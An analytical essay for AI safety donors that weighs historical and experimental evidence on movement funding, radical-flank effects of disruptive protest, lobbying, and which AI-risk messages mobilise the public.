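AI safety donors were paying for research and think tanks before PauseAI existed, so the civil rights pattern, in which funding followed protest, is a poor guide to how that field grew. It fits the opposition to data centers better. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states, which organise over water, electricity bills and noise. If foundations behave as they did in the 1960s, they will fund these groups late and favour those with offices and staff.

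### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* makes the strongest case that a funder changed what a movement worked on. In 1922 the heir Charles Garland put his inheritance into a fund for radical causes. Its first grants to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) supported a campaign against lynching. By the 1930s the NAACP was concentrating on segregated schools, the work that led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Francis argues that the Garland Fund was a principal cause of the change, and calls the process "movement capture".

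She read the records of both organisations and sorted the business of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 by subject. Racial violence came first in every year until 1931, and education then overtook it. In May 1929 the fund's directors had stopped taking applications and decided to support only projects that they or their committees proposed. A year later they voted six to five to approve $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing. The plan included nothing for the campaign against lynching.

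Letters from that spring show the NAACP's Walter White stalling while Morris Ernst, a director of the fund, pressed him for a programme. When White finally sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested", he added that he had "no pride of authorship". The NAACP could hardly refuse, since no other donor had ever given it $1,000 or more.

These letters are good evidence that the fund shaped the 1930 proposal. The board minutes are weaker evidence of a change in the NAACP's own priorities, because a board with a large education grant has to discuss education in order to run it. The Depression also mattered. It cut the grant to $10,000, and the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, then decided that so little money could pay for work on only one issue. The historian John Fabian Witt disputes who captured whom. According to Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland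 Fund*, Witt contends that NAACP leaders quietly turned the fund's money towards plans they already had. (This Ernst is a legal historian writing in 2020, not the fund's director.)

Some of the conditions Francis describes exist in AI policy today. She expects capture when an organisation has few possible donors and is either young or short of money, as most advocacy groups in this field were. Coefficient Giving's recent shift from open applications to projects its own staff design also resembles the change the Garland Fund's directors made in 1929.

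However, the known cases look more like funders refusing money than capturing groups. The Center for AI Policy kept its licensing bill and closed. Capture would be harder to see, because a founder who expects a refusal may never propose the project. Researchers can see the pressure on White in his letters only because both sides' archives are open, whereas AI groups' correspondence with their funders is mostly private.

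Francis thinks *Brown* would never have happened without the Garland Fund's money, but she objects that the people at risk of lynching lost the chance to set the priorities.

### Do disruptive groups help moderate ones?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues that a blunt demand makes moderate proposals look safer. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested that idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

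In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. The researchers separately varied the group's methods, so that either it held peaceful marches or it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Every participant then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it. The other experiment did the same with climate groups, and the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand.

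Radical methods raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one, on different scales. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied, makes them comparable:

animal rights: (5.25 − 5.01) ÷ 1.70 = 0.14

climate: (73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 = 0.14

Both effects are small. In the first experiment, radical methods cut the disruptive group's own support from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderates' gain. The results did not differ by party.

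In the experiments, radical methods increased support for the moderates, but radical demands did not reliably do so. This counts against Elmore's argument, because PauseAI combines a sweeping demand with lawful marches and lobbying. StopAI, which uses blockades, is closer to the group that helped moderates, though unlike the invented groups it has not damaged property or attacked anyone.

Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one. AI groups are vulnerable to this. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, reporters quickly found the suspect's messages on PauseAI's server.

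Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, planned a week of blockades on the M25, the motorway around London, for November 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockades and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased.

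The survey had no control group, and the COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight. Social Change Lab, the British research group that ran the survey, points out that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which the summit should also have affected. This makes the summit a less likely explanation, but people who follow the news closely could have learned more about both groups at once. Social Change Lab also found weak evidence of polarisation. People who already disliked Friends of the Earth tended to become slightly less supportive of climate policy as they heard more about the blockades.

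A protest group can only make another group look moderate to people who have heard of both. Of the people surveyed, 92% said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and no AI group is that well known.

A larger experiment found that a moderate climate group did not benefit from the contrast with more extreme activists. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered study in which 8,001 French people read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure, or about no protest. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies.

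Other experiments fall in between:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran one study with 485 people and another with 455. Radicals increased support for moderates in the first. In the second they only damaged themselves.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *The Backlash Paradox of Radical Climate Protests* (2025) reports on two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which vandalism hurt the activists' standing but not the climate cause.
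- Joly, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, likewise found that people disliked obstructive climate protests without significantly changing their view of the activists' goals.
- Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used real news coverage instead of invented groups. Her team showed British adults articles drawn at random from two years of reporting on disruptive protests, and compared 2,573 readers with 649 people who saw none. The results are preliminary.

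Disruption fairly consistently reduces support for the groups that do it, while its effect on everyone else is small and uncertain in direction. A donor who funded blockades would mostly be hoping to help organisations other than the one they funded. The effects may also be brief. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that the initial backlash against disruptive animal rights protests does not last. The gains that Ostarek and colleagues measured after two weeks might also fade.

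### Protest, votes and lobbying money

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, 2013) looks beyond attitudes to a movement's effect on votes in Congress. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Fewer people turned out where it rained. Since the weather that day had nothing to do with local politics, comparing rainy places with dry ones shows the effect of a bigger rally.

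Places with good weather on the day of the April 2009 Tea Party rallies developed stronger local movements and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester added well over one extra vote, and representatives from those places also voted more conservatively. Few studies of protest can support such a strong claim about cause, because most can't rule out that protests are larger where people already agree. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) has the same problem. It reports that counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50% more federal anti-poverty money than others, but those counties may also have been better at applying for it.

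The Tea Party result supports funding peaceful organisers, but with large reservations. The rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the largest march devoted to AI risk drew about 300. Tea Party supporters also had an obvious party to vote for, while Americans who fear superintelligence often have to choose between two candidates who have said little about it. The finding that applies better to AI campaigning is that one day's turnout strengthened local groups that were still active eighteen months later, so a donor might do better to pay for organisers who keep in touch with marchers than for the march itself.

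*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, is a comparable study of inside-track work. The researchers asked Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, and followed 98 such issues from 1999 to 2002. On about 60% of them, policy had not changed after four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often. Baumgartner and his co-authors did not conclude that money is useless, because they argued that existing policy already reflects earlier battles that the wealthy mostly won, and that whoever defends it has a great advantage.

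That should slightly reassure AI safety donors, who face a far richer industry. The side seeking change has the harder task, whether it is the industry pushing for the failed federal ban on state AI laws or safety groups pushing for a licensing law. The study also suggests judging lobbyists over longer periods. If most issues don't move in four years, the Center for AI Policy's failure to win a law in two means little.

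The finding carries over less well in other respects. The issues in the sample often had wealthy interests on both sides, and the research predates super PACs, which began in 2010. It also covered only subjects that lobbyists were already working on, so it doesn't show whether money can keep a subject off the agenda. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a gloomier study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, in which the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The essay argues that money decides disputes that get little public attention, while votes decide prominent ones. Most public campaigning relies on that theory, but neither study tested it on an issue as new as AI.

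### Polls and experiments on AI

The public already agrees with much of what AI campaigners want. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most US voters in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant losing the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A similar survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 also found majority support for stricter rules.

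Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that AI had not yet become strongly polarising. Respondents knew little about it, expected it to be bad for jobs and wanted government to act. The team also recorded whether people signed real petitions, which is a better test than asking their opinion because signing takes some effort.

If most people already favour regulation, a campaign that raises support by a few points achieves little, and campaigners need people to act on the opinion they hold. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial of what moves people to act, in which 3,467 British adults each read about a possible harm from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental damage moved people most, scoring 100 on the lab's index. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38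 and human extinction 14, the lowest. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

*AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, an independent test by the Centre for Future Generations on 1,063 people, also found that messages about existential risk did poorly, ranking last in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The two tests had different results on what works best, perhaps because they used different messages and different publics.

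These results challenge the approach of MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI, which all lead with extinction. They matter least for ControlAI's private briefings of legislators. They also come from tests of a short text, and a longer explanation may do better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The people who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the event had no comparison group, and people who attend a talk on extinction and already put the risk at 50% are not typical voters.

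In experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings of extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms. A donor could therefore fund messages about both without expecting one to undermine the other.

The essay also compares PauseAI's 300 marchers with the more than 1,800 people who signed a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition is much easier than marching through London. The larger problem for a donor is that someone who signs because of water use may lose interest once the company promises to recycle its water. Social Change Lab's petition asked for AI regulation in general, so its trial can't show how many of the signers would support a licensing law or a pause.

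There is less evidence on whether campaigns divide people by party. *UK Compass*, a 2026 survey of 2,774 British adults, tested five messages about AI policy. Hopeful messages that didn't say who was responsible for delivering the promised future did well at first, but lost their appeal when people thought about them. They also split opinion by party. This matters to inside-track groups as much as to protesters, because vague optimism is a common way to talk about AI without offending officials. Message tests can't show what happens when party leaders take opposite sides. The American polls were all taken before the November 2026 election, in which safety donors mostly helped to defeat Republicans.

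*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* objects to organisations surveying people to find whatever message will turn them against AI. The objection has some force even for donors who want strict regulation, because a test of what mobilises people does not check whether the message is true or whether the sponsor believes it describes the main danger. An Open Philanthropy staff member had a similar fear about winning quickly with bad arguments.

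Research of this kind costs little compared with the grants it could inform. In Manifund's *How to Mobilize People on AI Risk*, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to run message experiments in Britain and the United States, study past campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and interview movement leaders. The average Coefficient Giving grant in 2025 would pay for 34 such projects. The lab said that virtually no empirical research existed on mobilising people over AI. It is not a disinterested judge of protest, since its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate activism, so a donor might want a second team to repeat the work.

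Anton Leicht and some funders fear that protesters will damage the credibility of AI safety experts. Nobody seems to have tested this, and doing so would be the most useful new experiment. Researchers could show some people news of a PauseAI march, others news of a StopAI blockade and others no protest news, then ask how much they trust the scientists who advise governments on AI. Officials would be harder to recruit than the public, but their answers would matter more to a donor who funds think tanks.
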